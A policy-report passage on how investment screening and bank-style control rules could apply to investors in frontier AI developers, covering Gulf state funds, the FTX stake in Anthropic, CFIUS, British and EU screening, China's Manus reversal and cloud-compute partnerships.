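The objection is weaker because investors were already keeping their stakes just below the Fed's lines. Stakes of just under 10% were common before 2008, which shows that experienced investors knew roughly where the lines were long before the Fed put them in a table. Publishing the lines mainly helped investors who could not afford the advice that experienced investors had. The Fed did become somewhat less strict, allowing investors more directors and taking a more relaxed view of threats to sell shares. It described the changes as mostly technical and expected no major effect on the banking industry.

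The Fed or another agency also supervises the bank itself, so if an investor with no formal control pushes the bank into reckless lending, examiners can deal with the lending directly.

### The 2026 proposal on loans to insiders

At the end of July 2026, the Fed proposed using the 2020 presumptions in a rewritten Regulation O, which restricts loans by banks to their executives, directors and large shareholders. Campbell (2026), in *Fed proposes higher threshold for extending credit to bank 'insiders'*, reported that the changes would let these insiders borrow more. For example, the amount that requires board approval would rise from $500,000 to $2 million.

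Under Regulation O, anyone with more than 10% of a bank's voting shares counts as an insider, and so does any company that person controls. The regulation presumes that a shareholder controls a company if they own more than 10% of a class of the company's voting shares and nobody else owns more. If an index fund manager's funds hold 12% of a bank and 11% of an airline, and no one holds more of the airline, the airline becomes an insider of the bank. The bank's loans to the airline then face special limits, even though the fund manager may have nothing to do with them.

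The proposed exemption, described in Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve proposes comprehensive modernization of Regulation O* (2026), would cover a fund manager only if it triggered none of the 2020 presumptions for any bank or bank holding company and was not affiliated with one. No single fund could hold more than 10% of a class of voting shares in a bank or bank holding company, and neither could the manager's non-index funds combined.

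Under the temporary relief regulators now give fund managers, a manager with 15% or more of a bank's shares must have given the Fed passivity commitments. The proposal would rely on the presumptions instead of those commitments. The Fed could still withdraw the exemption if a manager abused it by trying to steer a bank's loans towards other companies in its funds. All those companies would then immediately become insiders of every bank in which the manager was a large shareholder.

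The Fed also asked whether Regulation O should adopt the whole 2020 framework. It extended the comment deadline from 5 October to 4 November (Federal Reserve, 2026). The temporary relief expires on 1 January 2027, or earlier if a final rule on the subject takes effect, unless regulators extend it.

### Tiers for the investors in an AI developer

The Fed's tiers would not catch the foreign fund with 8% of an AI developer either, because the Fed would presume that a fund with less than 10% of the votes and no other ties had no control. The Fed would presume control if the fund also bought enough non-voting shares to reach a third of the total equity, or if a tenth of the developer's spending went to the fund. CFIUS has no fixed limit for total equity or business relationships. The rule on business relationships would matter most for cloud companies that both invest in developers and sell them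 computing power.

Some of the Fed's choices would fit AI developers badly. To keep the rule simple, the Fed made it ignore whether someone else holds a majority of the votes. The rule would presume that a 12% investor with a large supply contract had control, even if a founder's super-voting shares could outvote everyone else combined. That may be right if the developer could not survive without the contract, but otherwise the regulator would be scrutinizing the wrong shareholder.

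The Fed's method of measuring total equity can also give odd results for a company that has lost a lot of money. Suppose ordinary shareholders put $700 million into a developer and one investor puts in $300 million for preferred shares, which rank ahead of ordinary shares if the company is sold or wound up. The developer then loses $500 million. The Fed's method subtracts the loss from the ordinary shares, leaving $200 million, and keeps the preferred shares at $300 million. The investor who supplied 30% of the money therefore counts as holding 60% of the equity.

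Commenters raised this problem on behalf of start-ups in 2019. The Fed kept the method but required an investor to recalculate only when it acquires more equity. An investor that joined a developer's next funding round might then find it had become a controller.

The lesson of 2008 for AI developers is mostly about the consequences of being found to have control. Investors avoided control as the Fed defined it because it brought permanent supervision, limits on their other businesses and a duty to rescue the bank. AI developers also need enormous amounts of capital, and a technology company would be unlikely to invest in one if that meant giving up its other products. Congress could avoid much of this problem by combining the Fed's broad definition of control with the lighter procedure of the 1978 Act, which does not put the buyer under continuing supervision. Investors would have less reason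 to keep their involvement just short of control, but the regulator would also have less power over those who acquired it.

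## Investment screening in Britain, the EU and China, and what screening costs

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, lets a minister review acquisitions by domestic as well as foreign buyers, and block them or attach conditions if they threaten national security. A team of officials called the Investment Security Unit handles the cases. In the United States, CFIUS cannot review an American citizen's purchase of an American AI developer.

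### When a buyer in Britain has to give notice

Buyers must notify the British government of larger purchases of companies in 17 sensitive sectors, including artificial intelligence, defence and data infrastructure. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities)* regulations define these sectors and cover a company only if it carries on a listed activity in the United Kingdom. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI developer, in 2014, before the Act existed. A buyer of such a company today would almost certainly have to notify the government.

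Section 8 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* sets the thresholds. A buyer needs approval before its holding rises above 25% or 50%, or reaches 75%. These percentages apply separately to shares and to votes, and shares count by their nominal value whether or not they carry votes. A foreign fund that bought 30% of a developer in non-voting shares would therefore have to give notice in Britain, although it might avoid CFIUS review.

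A founder who goes from 45% to 55% of the votes needs approval just as an outsider would, but one who has held 55% since the company began has made no acquisition to report.

Below 25%, the minister can still "call in" a purchase for review if it gives the buyer material influence over the company's policy. The material influence test comes from British merger control, where officials may look for it in stakes of 15% or more, and occasionally in smaller ones. They consider board seats, agreements with the company, and whether the company depends on the investor's money. The foreign fund in the CFIUS example, with 8% of a developer's votes and no special rights, would probably avoid review in Britain too, though a British minister could argue for review on the grounds that the developer depended on the fund's money.

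The call-in power also covers assets, including software, algorithms and trade secrets with a link to Britain. The minister could therefore review a sale of model weights even if the company that made them had not changed owners.

A notifiable acquisition completed without approval is void. White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026) explains that the buyer can apply for retrospective validation. The law also allows fines of up to £10 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher. The minister can call in other deals for review up to five years after they close. Voiding a purchase is simpler in principle than the American procedure, in which the government had to sue to make Suirui sell Jupiter Systems. But an American court might not accept that a British statute had cancelled a transfer of shares in a Delaware company.

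Officials have 30 working days to clear a notified deal or call it in. A call-in starts a review of another 30 working days, which the minister can extend by 45, and then further if the buyer agrees. When deciding whether to call in a deal, the minister considers how sensitive the company is, what risk the buyer poses and how much control the buyer would gain.

The minister's test concerns national security, not general fitness, so a British billionaire's fraud conviction would matter only if it suggested a danger to the country. Still, the Act gives the minister a legal basis for stopping a dangerous British buyer from acquiring an AI developer, while American screening law provides no similar power over American buyers.

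### The British figures for 2025–26

The latest totals, for the year to March 2026, come from the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). The table also includes the share of call-ins involving AI, from Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026), and earlier counts from *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, Dan Spacie's commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank.

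| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications reviewed | 847 | 1,079 | 1,220 |
| Notified deals called in | 37 | 49 | 54 |
| Final orders (conditions or a block) | 5 | 17 | 9 |
| Deals blocked | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of all call-ins involving AI | 15% | 21% | 7% |

The government also called in six deals in 2025–26 that nobody had notified, and three of them ended in final orders. That is a much higher rate than for notified deals, so the officials who look for unreported purchases seem to be finding some that matter. They identified 42 possible cases of buyers completing a deal without the required approval. The government fined none of these buyers and has never fined anyone for failing to notify.

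The AI percentages imply about 12 call-ins in 2024–25 and about four the following year. With numbers this small, a few unusual deals could explain the fall. AI was not among the sectors covered by the nine final orders.

Buyers linked to Britain accounted for 72% of accepted notifications, just over half of call-ins and five final orders, according to *It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026). Buyers linked to China accounted for 2% of notifications but 30% of call-ins and three final orders. The British figures are weaker evidence that ministers restrain domestic buyers than they look, because one deal can count under several countries and a buyer may count as British based on where its headquarters are.

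In the year's only blocked deal, a planned British joint venture with a Chinese company, Anhui Boundary Innovative Materials Technology, would have acquired assets from Versarien, a British maker of graphene products. The direct buyer would have been British, but the security concern could easily have been about its Chinese partner.

### Narrowing the definition of AI

The current rules cover companies that research or develop AI for identifying people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. Many ordinary businesses now do some of this with software they bought.

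On 12 March 2026 the government announced that it would narrow the AI category to companies that create or modify AI systems themselves. Its response to a consultation on the notification regulations (UK Government, 2026) says most companies that only use AI will no longer need to notify, and the government will exclude some routine testing and modification. Some respondents asked for a computing-power threshold like the one in New York's RAISE Act, but the government's list of planned changes does not include one.

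The new definition would still cover any frontier developer working in Britain. It needs secondary legislation and had not yet taken effect in late September, when Spacie was writing.

In July 2026 the British government announced it would move the Investment Security Unit from the Cabinet Office to the business department, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). That department also tries to attract investment, which could make it more reluctant to block a large purchase.

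### The European Union's rules

The EU's first screening law, passed in 2019, created a system for sharing information. A country that was screening a foreign investment told the European Commission and the other member states, which could comment. The Commission could give an opinion, but the country made its own decision. The law listed AI among the technologies that governments might consider, but it did not require any country to screen investments. When it entered into force that April, 14 member states had no screening mechanism, according to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*.

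The 2019 law also did not generally cover foreign buyers that used a company established in the EU. The EU's Court of Justice held this in 2023, when it ruled against Hungary for stopping a Hungarian company, ultimately owned from Bermuda, from buying a gravel quarry. The court also held that gravel supply was not important enough to justify the restriction on other grounds.

A revised regulation deals with both problems. Every member state must screen foreign investments in a common list of sensitive areas, including artificial intelligence, military equipment, energy and digital infrastructure, even when foreigners invest through subsidiaries in the EU (Agence Europe, *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments*, 2026). Governments must also be able to call in deals that nobody notified for review, for between 15 months and five years after completion (Arthur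 Cox, *FDI Screening in Ireland*, 2026).

The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 January 2028, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026). Until then, an EU country can still choose not to screen foreign investment.

Even after 2028 each government will decide for itself, so a fund investing in a developer with subsidiaries in several countries could face several reviews and receive different decisions. The regulation also sets no requirements for European buyers, so it would not apply if a French billionaire bought Mistral, a French AI developer. Member states may adopt broader rules, as Paul, Weiss' *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026) notes, so a country could copy the British approach.

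### China's review of Meta and Manus

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The company behind it, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it rebranded as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Meta bought the company in December 2025 for about $2 billion.

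China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would look into Meta's purchase of Manus, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that in March the authorities called the founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country. Meta said the deal had met all legal requirements.

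On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, says this was probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under security review rules that took effect in 2021. Those rules require investors to report deals in important technologies if they would gain actual control. An investor has actual control with half the equity, or with less if it can significantly influence decisions about matters such as staff, finances or technology.

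The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. It referred to the Manus "project" instead of naming a legal entity, which the law firm O'Melveny interprets as a sign that officials were focused on the Chinese business behind the Singapore company. Chinese law makes security review decisions final, so neither Meta nor Manus could have asked a court to examine the evidence, which Ralls was able to do in the United States.

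By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing links with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete data they had generated since 29 December, the date of the acquisition, and asked them to back it up. By September, the founders were running the company again. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) described its future ownership as unresolved and reported talks about Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

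China reversed a completed sale of an AI company within about eight months, whereas Suirui kept control of Jupiter for most of a year after President Trump ordered it to sell. But China succeeded partly because the founders were in Beijing, where the authorities could stop them from leaving. A government with only a legal claim against a company in Singapore would have had much less leverage.

The reversal was also incomplete. Manus employees had worked in Meta's Singapore office for months, and Meta's engineers may have learned a good deal about the product. Deleting records does not erase anything they learned, and nobody can measure how much that was. A buyer could learn even more from a few months inside a company that trains frontier models.

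The Manus review had a different purpose from vetting the owner of a bank or casino. Officials seem to have wanted to keep technology and skilled people within China's reach. They did not publicly question Meta's honesty or competence, and they would probably have refused a more suitable buyer from the same country too.

### The cost of waiting

Screening delays even the purchases it approves. In 2025–26 the British unit took an average of 11 working days to accept a mandatory notification as complete, up from seven the year before, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). It then had 30 working days to decide, so a harmless purchase could take about eight weeks to clear. Deals that ended in a final order took a median of 122 working days from notification, or nearly six months.

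Goodwin adds four deals that the parties abandoned after a call-in and calculates that the government intervened in about 1.1% of cases. Its lawyers suggest that the rate may be low because investors have stopped proposing risky deals, or because the law requires notice of too many harmless ones. The first explanation would mean that the law has an effect, good or bad, that its statistics miss, while the second would mean that much of the screening effort produces only paperwork.

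### Estimating investment that never happens

Official statistics leave out deals that investors never proposed. To estimate those, economists often take the change in investment in industries that a new screening law covers and subtract the change in similar industries that it doesn't cover.

Comparing screened industries with unscreened ones can exaggerate the loss when investors move their money from one to the other. Suppose a screened industry and an unscreened one each attract 100 foreign deals a year. After the law passes, ten investors switch, so the screened industry attracts 90 deals and the other attracts 110. The comparison gives a loss of 20 deals, although the screened industry lost only ten and the country lost none.

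Other researchers study share prices, which should fall if investors think a law has made a profitable takeover less likely. In May 2014 France extended its screening to industries including energy, water, transport and telecommunications, while America's General Electric was trying to buy much of Alstom, a French engineering firm. Frattaroli (2020), in *Does protectionist anti-takeover legislation lead to managerial entrenchment?*, found that French companies in these industries lost market value and became less likely takeover targets, but found no evidence that their managers took advantage of the protection.

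The timing weakens that evidence, because the public fight over Alstom may have taught investors that the government would resist foreign takeovers with or without the new decree. A fall in share prices also measures only the loss to shareholders, not any security benefit to the public. Part of that loss is a premium that foreign buyers no longer have to pay.

The effect of FIRRMA, the 2018 law that extended CFIUS review to some small stakes, is especially hard to isolate. Its main regulations took effect in February 2020, weeks before the pandemic disrupted investment everywhere. Chinese investment in the United States had already fallen sharply after China tightened its controls on capital outflows in 2016. Simply comparing foreign venture funding before and after the law would therefore mix FIRRMA's effect with those of the pandemic and the Chinese controls.

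### Companies that raise tens of billions

Findings about ordinary companies apply poorly to frontier AI developers, partly because legal fees do not grow in proportion to the deal. If a review costs $200,000 in legal fees, that is 4% of a start-up's $5 million funding round but only 0.001% of a $20 billion round. Avoiding a review is therefore a good reason for a start-up, but not for a frontier developer, to turn away a small foreign investor.

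Delay matters more to a developer that needs the money for computing power, but the developer can often plan around it by taking money from domestic investors first and from foreign investors once they have approval. This works only if the domestic investors' money can cover the developer's bills in the meantime.

The French study is also of limited use here because it measured the value of being a possible takeover target. A developer that sells minority stakes to pay for data centres would lose more from a shortage of investors than from a ban on takeovers.

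Estimates based on the number of deals are even less informative, since they give a $10 million investment the same weight as a $10 billion one. Very few investors can supply $10 billion, and some of those are foreign governments' funds. If a review drives away one such fund, the number of deals hardly changes, but the developer may lose a large part of its funding round. The cost of screening to a developer would then depend mostly on how officials treated a few investors, and an average over hundreds of smaller deals cannot predict that.

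## Foreign state investment in US AI companies, 2022 to 2026

American AI developers have taken money from several foreign governments' funds. Singapore's state funds have invested in Anthropic, but most of the argument has been about investment from the Gulf monarchies. Funds and companies from the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Saudi Arabia own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, which merged with his rocket company SpaceX in early 2026.

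The table separates what an investor, a developer or a court has made public from what only the press has reported.

| Date | Investor | Purchase | Made public | Press reports only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi (UAE) | SpaceX shares | – | Both invested |
| December 2024 | Qatar Investment Authority, Oman Investment Authority | xAI, Series C round | Both took part | – |
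| 2024 | ATIC, part of the Mubadala fund (UAE) | Anthropic shares, from FTX's bankruptcy | About $500 million, or 2.8% | – |
| 2025 | MGX (UAE) | OpenAI, at a $300 billion valuation | A "major" investment | – |
| September 2025 | Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic, $13 billion round | A "significant" investor | – |
| Early 2026 | MGX | xAI, $20 billion round | Took part | – |
| February 2026 | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, same round | $3 billion | – |
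| February 2026 | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic, $30 billion round | MGX was a co-leader | MGX in talks to invest hundreds of millions |
| By May 2026 | MGX | OpenAI, $122 billion round | MGX was a co-leader | – |
| By June 2026 | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic, $65 billion round | Both took part | – |
| November 2026 | MGX | Anthropic, stock market listing | – | Bought more shares |

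Much of the information on Abu Dhabi comes from official accounts of MGX's board meetings, such as those from the Abu Dhabi Media Office (2025). Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026) describes the latest OpenAI purchase as MGX's fifth follow-on investment in the company, which implies at least six purchases in all. The Qatari entries rely on Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) and Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

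Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, is the only investor in the table known to have announced how much it put into a funding round. According to Fortune (2026), it called itself a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI, and its shares later became SpaceX shares. The two Abu Dhabi companies in the first row had bought into SpaceX in 2022, so its merger with xAI made them part owners of an AI developer without a new purchase.

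The public record shows no board seat, veto or special information right for any of these investors. That is weak evidence that they have none, because private companies rarely publish their shareholder agreements. When MGX joined Anthropic's February funding round, EnterpriseAM said it was unclear whether the fund would get board seats at the developers it backs.

### How much of Anthropic MGX owns

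MGX has not published its percentage of Anthropic, but available figures imply that it owned at least 1% on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares were first listed. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* cites an MGX spokesperson as saying that the fund had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion when trading closed that day. The holding must have been worth more than that, since the gain excludes what MGX paid, and Anthropic's value peaked at about $2 trillion that day.

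That is hard to reconcile with the reported size of the February purchase. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, in a round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Shares from that round had risen four- or fivefold by the listing, so even a $900 million investment would have gained less than $4 billion. MGX must have either invested much more than reported, in that round or the next, or bought shares earlier at a far lower price.

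There is some evidence that MGX had bought Anthropic shares earlier. Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's first board meeting of 2026* (2026) describes the February purchase as a "follow-on" investment, which means MGX was already a shareholder. Yet EnterpriseAM wrote that month that Qatar's fund had been Anthropic's only known Middle Eastern backer, so a foreign state's fund could apparently own part of a leading AI developer without the business press noticing.

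MGX has little voting power at Anthropic. The shares sold to the public carry one vote each, but under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A trust with no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the directors. Amazon and Google own much more of Anthropic than MGX does but generally have no votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). If MGX owns between 1% and 1.5% of the company, all in voting shares, it has roughly 1% of the votes.

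### Who directs MGX

MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the country's president. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 launched MGX in 2024. Tahnoon also chairs G42. Executives from both founding companies sit on MGX's board, Semafor reports, and its chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, came from Mubadala.

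Most large investors want AI developers to make money. An official responsible for a country's security has other reasons to be interested in them, such as getting access to surveillance tools or learning early what the next models can do. That doesn't prove that Tahnoon uses MGX this way, and the fund's results would also satisfy an investor who only wanted to make money.

*MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reported that MGX had raised close to $50 billion, relying on outside investors for the first time. A regulator that wanted to vet MGX would therefore have to ask who those investors are as well as who runs the fund. Asking only for the beneficial owner would normally identify the people who run MGX but not its outside investors.

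MGX sees no conflict in backing three rival developers. Semafor reports that MGX thinks each has a different strength, with OpenAI ahead among consumers and Anthropic among businesses. A fund that owns 1% of each of three companies doesn't control any of them, and it has less reason to sabotage one if it profits whichever wins.

But the three holdings give MGX a better bargaining position. A developer that refuses a request risks the fund putting its next few billion dollars into a competitor. If MGX receives private information from more than one developer, it can also compare their spending, sales and plans, which the developers are not supposed to share with each other. And a government that wants access to the best models, whoever makes them, already has a relationship with each company.

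### How a small shareholder could gain influence

Private companies often give large investors regular financial reports. These might show how much a developer plans to spend on computing power, and so roughly when it expects to train its next model, but they would not normally contain technical secrets. These reports become less valuable once a company is listed, because American securities rules generally stop listed companies from giving important news to favoured shareholders first. Anthropic and SpaceX are now listed.

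The prospect of further investment is probably a stronger source of influence. Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on computing power by June 2026, according to Semafor. A developer that expects to need another funding round has a reason to please a shareholder that keeps investing, as MGX has in OpenAI. The Federal Reserve uses the same reasoning to count non-voting shares when it decides who controls a bank.

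The influence this gives a fund depends on how easily the developer could replace it. Anthropic's February round had at least four other co-leaders. If MGX supplied less than $1 billion of the $30 billion, as the press reports suggest, its refusal would have been only an inconvenience. The November listing raised $81.3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*, and investors had ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer, so Anthropic had little reason to feel dependent on Abu Dhabi that week. A developer trying to raise money after a bad year would be in a weaker position.

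Data centres can tie a developer to a foreign government more closely than shares do, and control of computing power can amount to control of the developer even without any shares. A shareholder that dislikes a company's decisions can sell its shares, but a government that hosts the company's computers can delay permits, cut off power or demand access to the buildings. G42 is building a large cluster in Abu Dhabi, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle and the chip maker Nvidia. MGX and its partners have bought the operator Aligned Data Centers.

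For chips, Gulf states mostly depend on the United States, because they need its permission to import the most advanced ones. An American developer that wants to build in the Gulf will probably lobby for that permission. A Gulf investor could therefore get a policy it wants without voting its shares. The developer might have wanted the same policy anyway, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether the investor had influenced the developer.

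### Dario Amodei's memo on Gulf money

On 20 July 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED's *Leaked Memo: Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* made the message public. The plan appeared to conflict with Amodei's earlier argument that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

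His main argument was that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without that money Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" (Oladimeji, 2025, *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*). He admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators and said he was "not thrilled about it".

Amodei also argued that a narrow, purely financial investment would not give these governments power over the technology. A shareholder without special rights can't copy a model or order the company to change one. Amodei still opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf because they would put a crucial part of the AI supply chain in authoritarian hands.

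That argument is sound on formal control, and Anthropic's later share structure strengthens it. But Amodei conceded in the memo that the implied promise of money in future rounds could give Gulf investors some soft power. He worried that the largest investments might come with requests for other things, such as data centres. He proposed to find out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to such requests, and to refuse any that investors made.

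This is the best evidence available that passive investors can gain influence, because Amodei had every reason to downplay the problem. It also means that the safeguard was management's willingness to refuse requests, and outsiders can't check whether a company has refused one that neither side discloses.

Critics have looked for signs that the money has changed what Anthropic says. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) pointed out that a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026 warned at length about authoritarian AI but did not mention that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company. The omission is embarrassing, but it doesn't show that anyone in Abu Dhabi asked for it. The paper was mainly about China, and most companies avoid offending their shareholders without being told to. So far there seems to be no public evidence that a Gulf investor has changed a decision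 at any of the three developers.

### CFIUS and the forced sale of Rain AI

There also appears to be no public record of CFIUS reviewing the stakes that MGX, Qatar's fund or Humain hold in these developers. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so it may have cleared some of these stakes, perhaps with conditions. It may also have had no power to review them if the investors received no special rights.

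The one known case in which CFIUS forced a Gulf investor out of an American AI company involved Rain AI, a Californian start-up designing chips inspired by the brain. Prosperity7, a venture fund belonging to the state oil company Saudi Aramco, led Rain's $25 million funding round in February 2022. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was an early backer of Rain.

In November 2023, Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* reported, citing unnamed sources, that CFIUS had told Prosperity7 at some point in the previous 12 months to undo the investment. The fund had therefore owned its shares for between nine and 21 months when the order came. It sold them to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley firm.

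CFIUS did not comment on the case or publish its reasons. Bloomberg linked the order to American worries about Gulf funds with close ties to China, where Aramco had invested billions. The terms of Prosperity7's investment are not public, but as lead investor it might well have had a board seat or access to technical information, either of which would have given CFIUS jurisdiction. Rain never became an important chip maker. After a failed acquisition, OpenAI acquired patents from Rain (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition*).

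Four years after Rain's funding round, Humain put $3 billion into xAI, 120 times as much as Rain had raised from all its investors. Both Humain and Prosperity7 ultimately answer to the Saudi state. By then, President Trump was courting Gulf investment, which President Biden's officials had treated with suspicion. The terms may also have differed, since investors in a small start-up can often get rights that shareholders in a giant company can't. Without CFIUS's reasoning in either case, nobody outside the government can tell how much of the difference in treatment was due to law and how much to politics.

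### FTX's shares in Anthropic

Anthropic's most notorious shareholder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was American. In 2022 his cryptocurrency business, best known for the exchange FTX, paid about $500 million for just under 8% of the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said that he had enough doubts about Bankman-Fried to give him non-voting shares and keep him off the board.

FTX went bankrupt that November, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for taking billions of dollars from his customers. The Anthropic shares now belonged to a bankrupt company whose managers had a duty to get the best price for its creditors.

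They sold the shares in 2024. The largest buyer was ATIC, the Mubadala company in the table, which paid about $500 million. The Dubai property group DAMAC paid $50 million for a tenth as many shares, at a price that valued Anthropic at $18 billion. Forbes's estimate, reported by Gulf News, implies that DAMAC's FTX shares were worth about $1.4 billion by November 2026, which would put ATIC's at about $14 billion. If Mubadala transferred ATIC's shares to MGX, they would explain most of the $20 billion gain, but neither has publicly confirmed this.

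The American Bazaar, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic turned down Saudi money during the sale on national security grounds. Anthropic did not stop Abu Dhabi from buying. The company chose between the two governments by its own standards, which it did not have to publish or apply to the next buyer.

Hardly any existing laws would have subjected Bankman-Fried to a review, even if they had covered AI developers. His 8% stake was too small to trigger a bank-style review in America or Britain. CFIUS probably could not have reviewed the purchase, because he was an American citizen and got no board seat. The exception is Nevada's casino law, which lets regulators order the holder of any share, even a non-voting one, to prove their suitability.

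An investigation in 2022 might still have cleared him, because he had no criminal record and politicians and famous investors were eager to meet him. The most useful step would have been to ask, as bank regulators do, where the purchase money came from, because prosecutors showed at the trial that he had used customers' deposits to make investments. He could have lied, as BCCI's nominees did to the Federal Reserve. But a regulator that could refuse anyone who failed to document their funds would have had a reasonable chance of stopping him without uncovering the fraud.

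It is less clear what a refusal would have protected. Bankman-Fried's shares carried no votes, so he could not use them to direct Anthropic, and his crimes hurt his own customers. His downfall mattered to Anthropic mainly because it led to the sale of a large block of its shares, at a time and to buyers the company had not chosen.

Most of these laws would not have required a review of ATIC's stake either, since it was even smaller, at under 3%. CFIUS could have reviewed the purchase only if it brought special rights. A fit-and-proper test would not have helped much, because everyone knew who ATIC was and where its money came from. The objection was to a foreign government owning any part of a frontier developer. A cap on foreign ownership addresses that directly, but a 25% limit like the one for shipping would almost certainly have allowed every Gulf stake in the table.

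## Control of AI developers through compute, cloud and contracts since 2019

Gulf funds own shares in AI developers but have no publicly known special rights, while cloud companies, which rent out computing power, often have such rights by contract. Developers need computing power, or "compute", to train models and run them for customers, and only a few companies can supply enough of it. Some of these suppliers also compete with the developers they serve and own shares in them.

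### How a supplier can steer a developer

A supplier's most direct power over a developer is to ration compute or cut it off. That power is greatest under an exclusive hosting agreement, because the developer is not allowed to buy compute elsewhere. A licence to the developer's models lets the supplier sell them itself. Consent rights can let the supplier block a deal between the developer and one of the supplier's rivals, and a revenue share gives the supplier part of the developer's income.

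The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found such terms, in varying combinations, in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and in Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC had ordered all five companies to hand over documents. At least one agreement gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. At least one effectively stopped the developer from releasing a model on its own service before the model was available on the partner's cloud.

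The staff also described "circular spending", in which a developer spends much of an investment on the investor's own cloud services. In 2023, for example, Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, and Amazon invested billions in Anthropic. The investor gets shares and a customer, while the developer has less money to spend with the investor's rivals. One cloud company wrote that it could resell the computing capacity, or use it, if its partner defaulted.

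Switching suppliers is also slow. Developers have to rewrite some of their software to use a different type of chip. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after agreeing to.

FTC staff did not decide whether any of this was illegal. They identified three risks to competition: suppliers might withhold compute from other developers, developers might become locked in, and cloud companies might use their partners' confidential information to build rival products. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that such a narrow and brief study could support only limited conclusions. The study is better evidence of what the contracts allowed than of how often suppliers used their rights. The published version also omits many names, so readers often can't tell which partnership a term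 comes from.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI has changed repeatedly since 2019. The table is based mainly on *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers.

| Date | Microsoft's investment | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Sole responsibility for selling new technology from the partnership, and a right to appoint a director, which Microsoft never used |
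| March 2021 | $2 billion, calculated from the published total | OpenAI may sell some technology itself |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | An agreement of about eight years, without the right to appoint a director |
| October 2024 | $750 million, according to press reports | Part of a $6.6 billion round with other investors |
| January 2025 | None | Microsoft gives up exclusivity over most new compute but keeps a right of first refusal |

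OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply new computing capacity before buying it elsewhere, under a right of first refusal. Microsoft waived its rights so that OpenAI could build additional capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. Microsoft remained the only host for OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, although OpenAI could still use the technology itself. The licence did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that is as capable as people at most valuable work.

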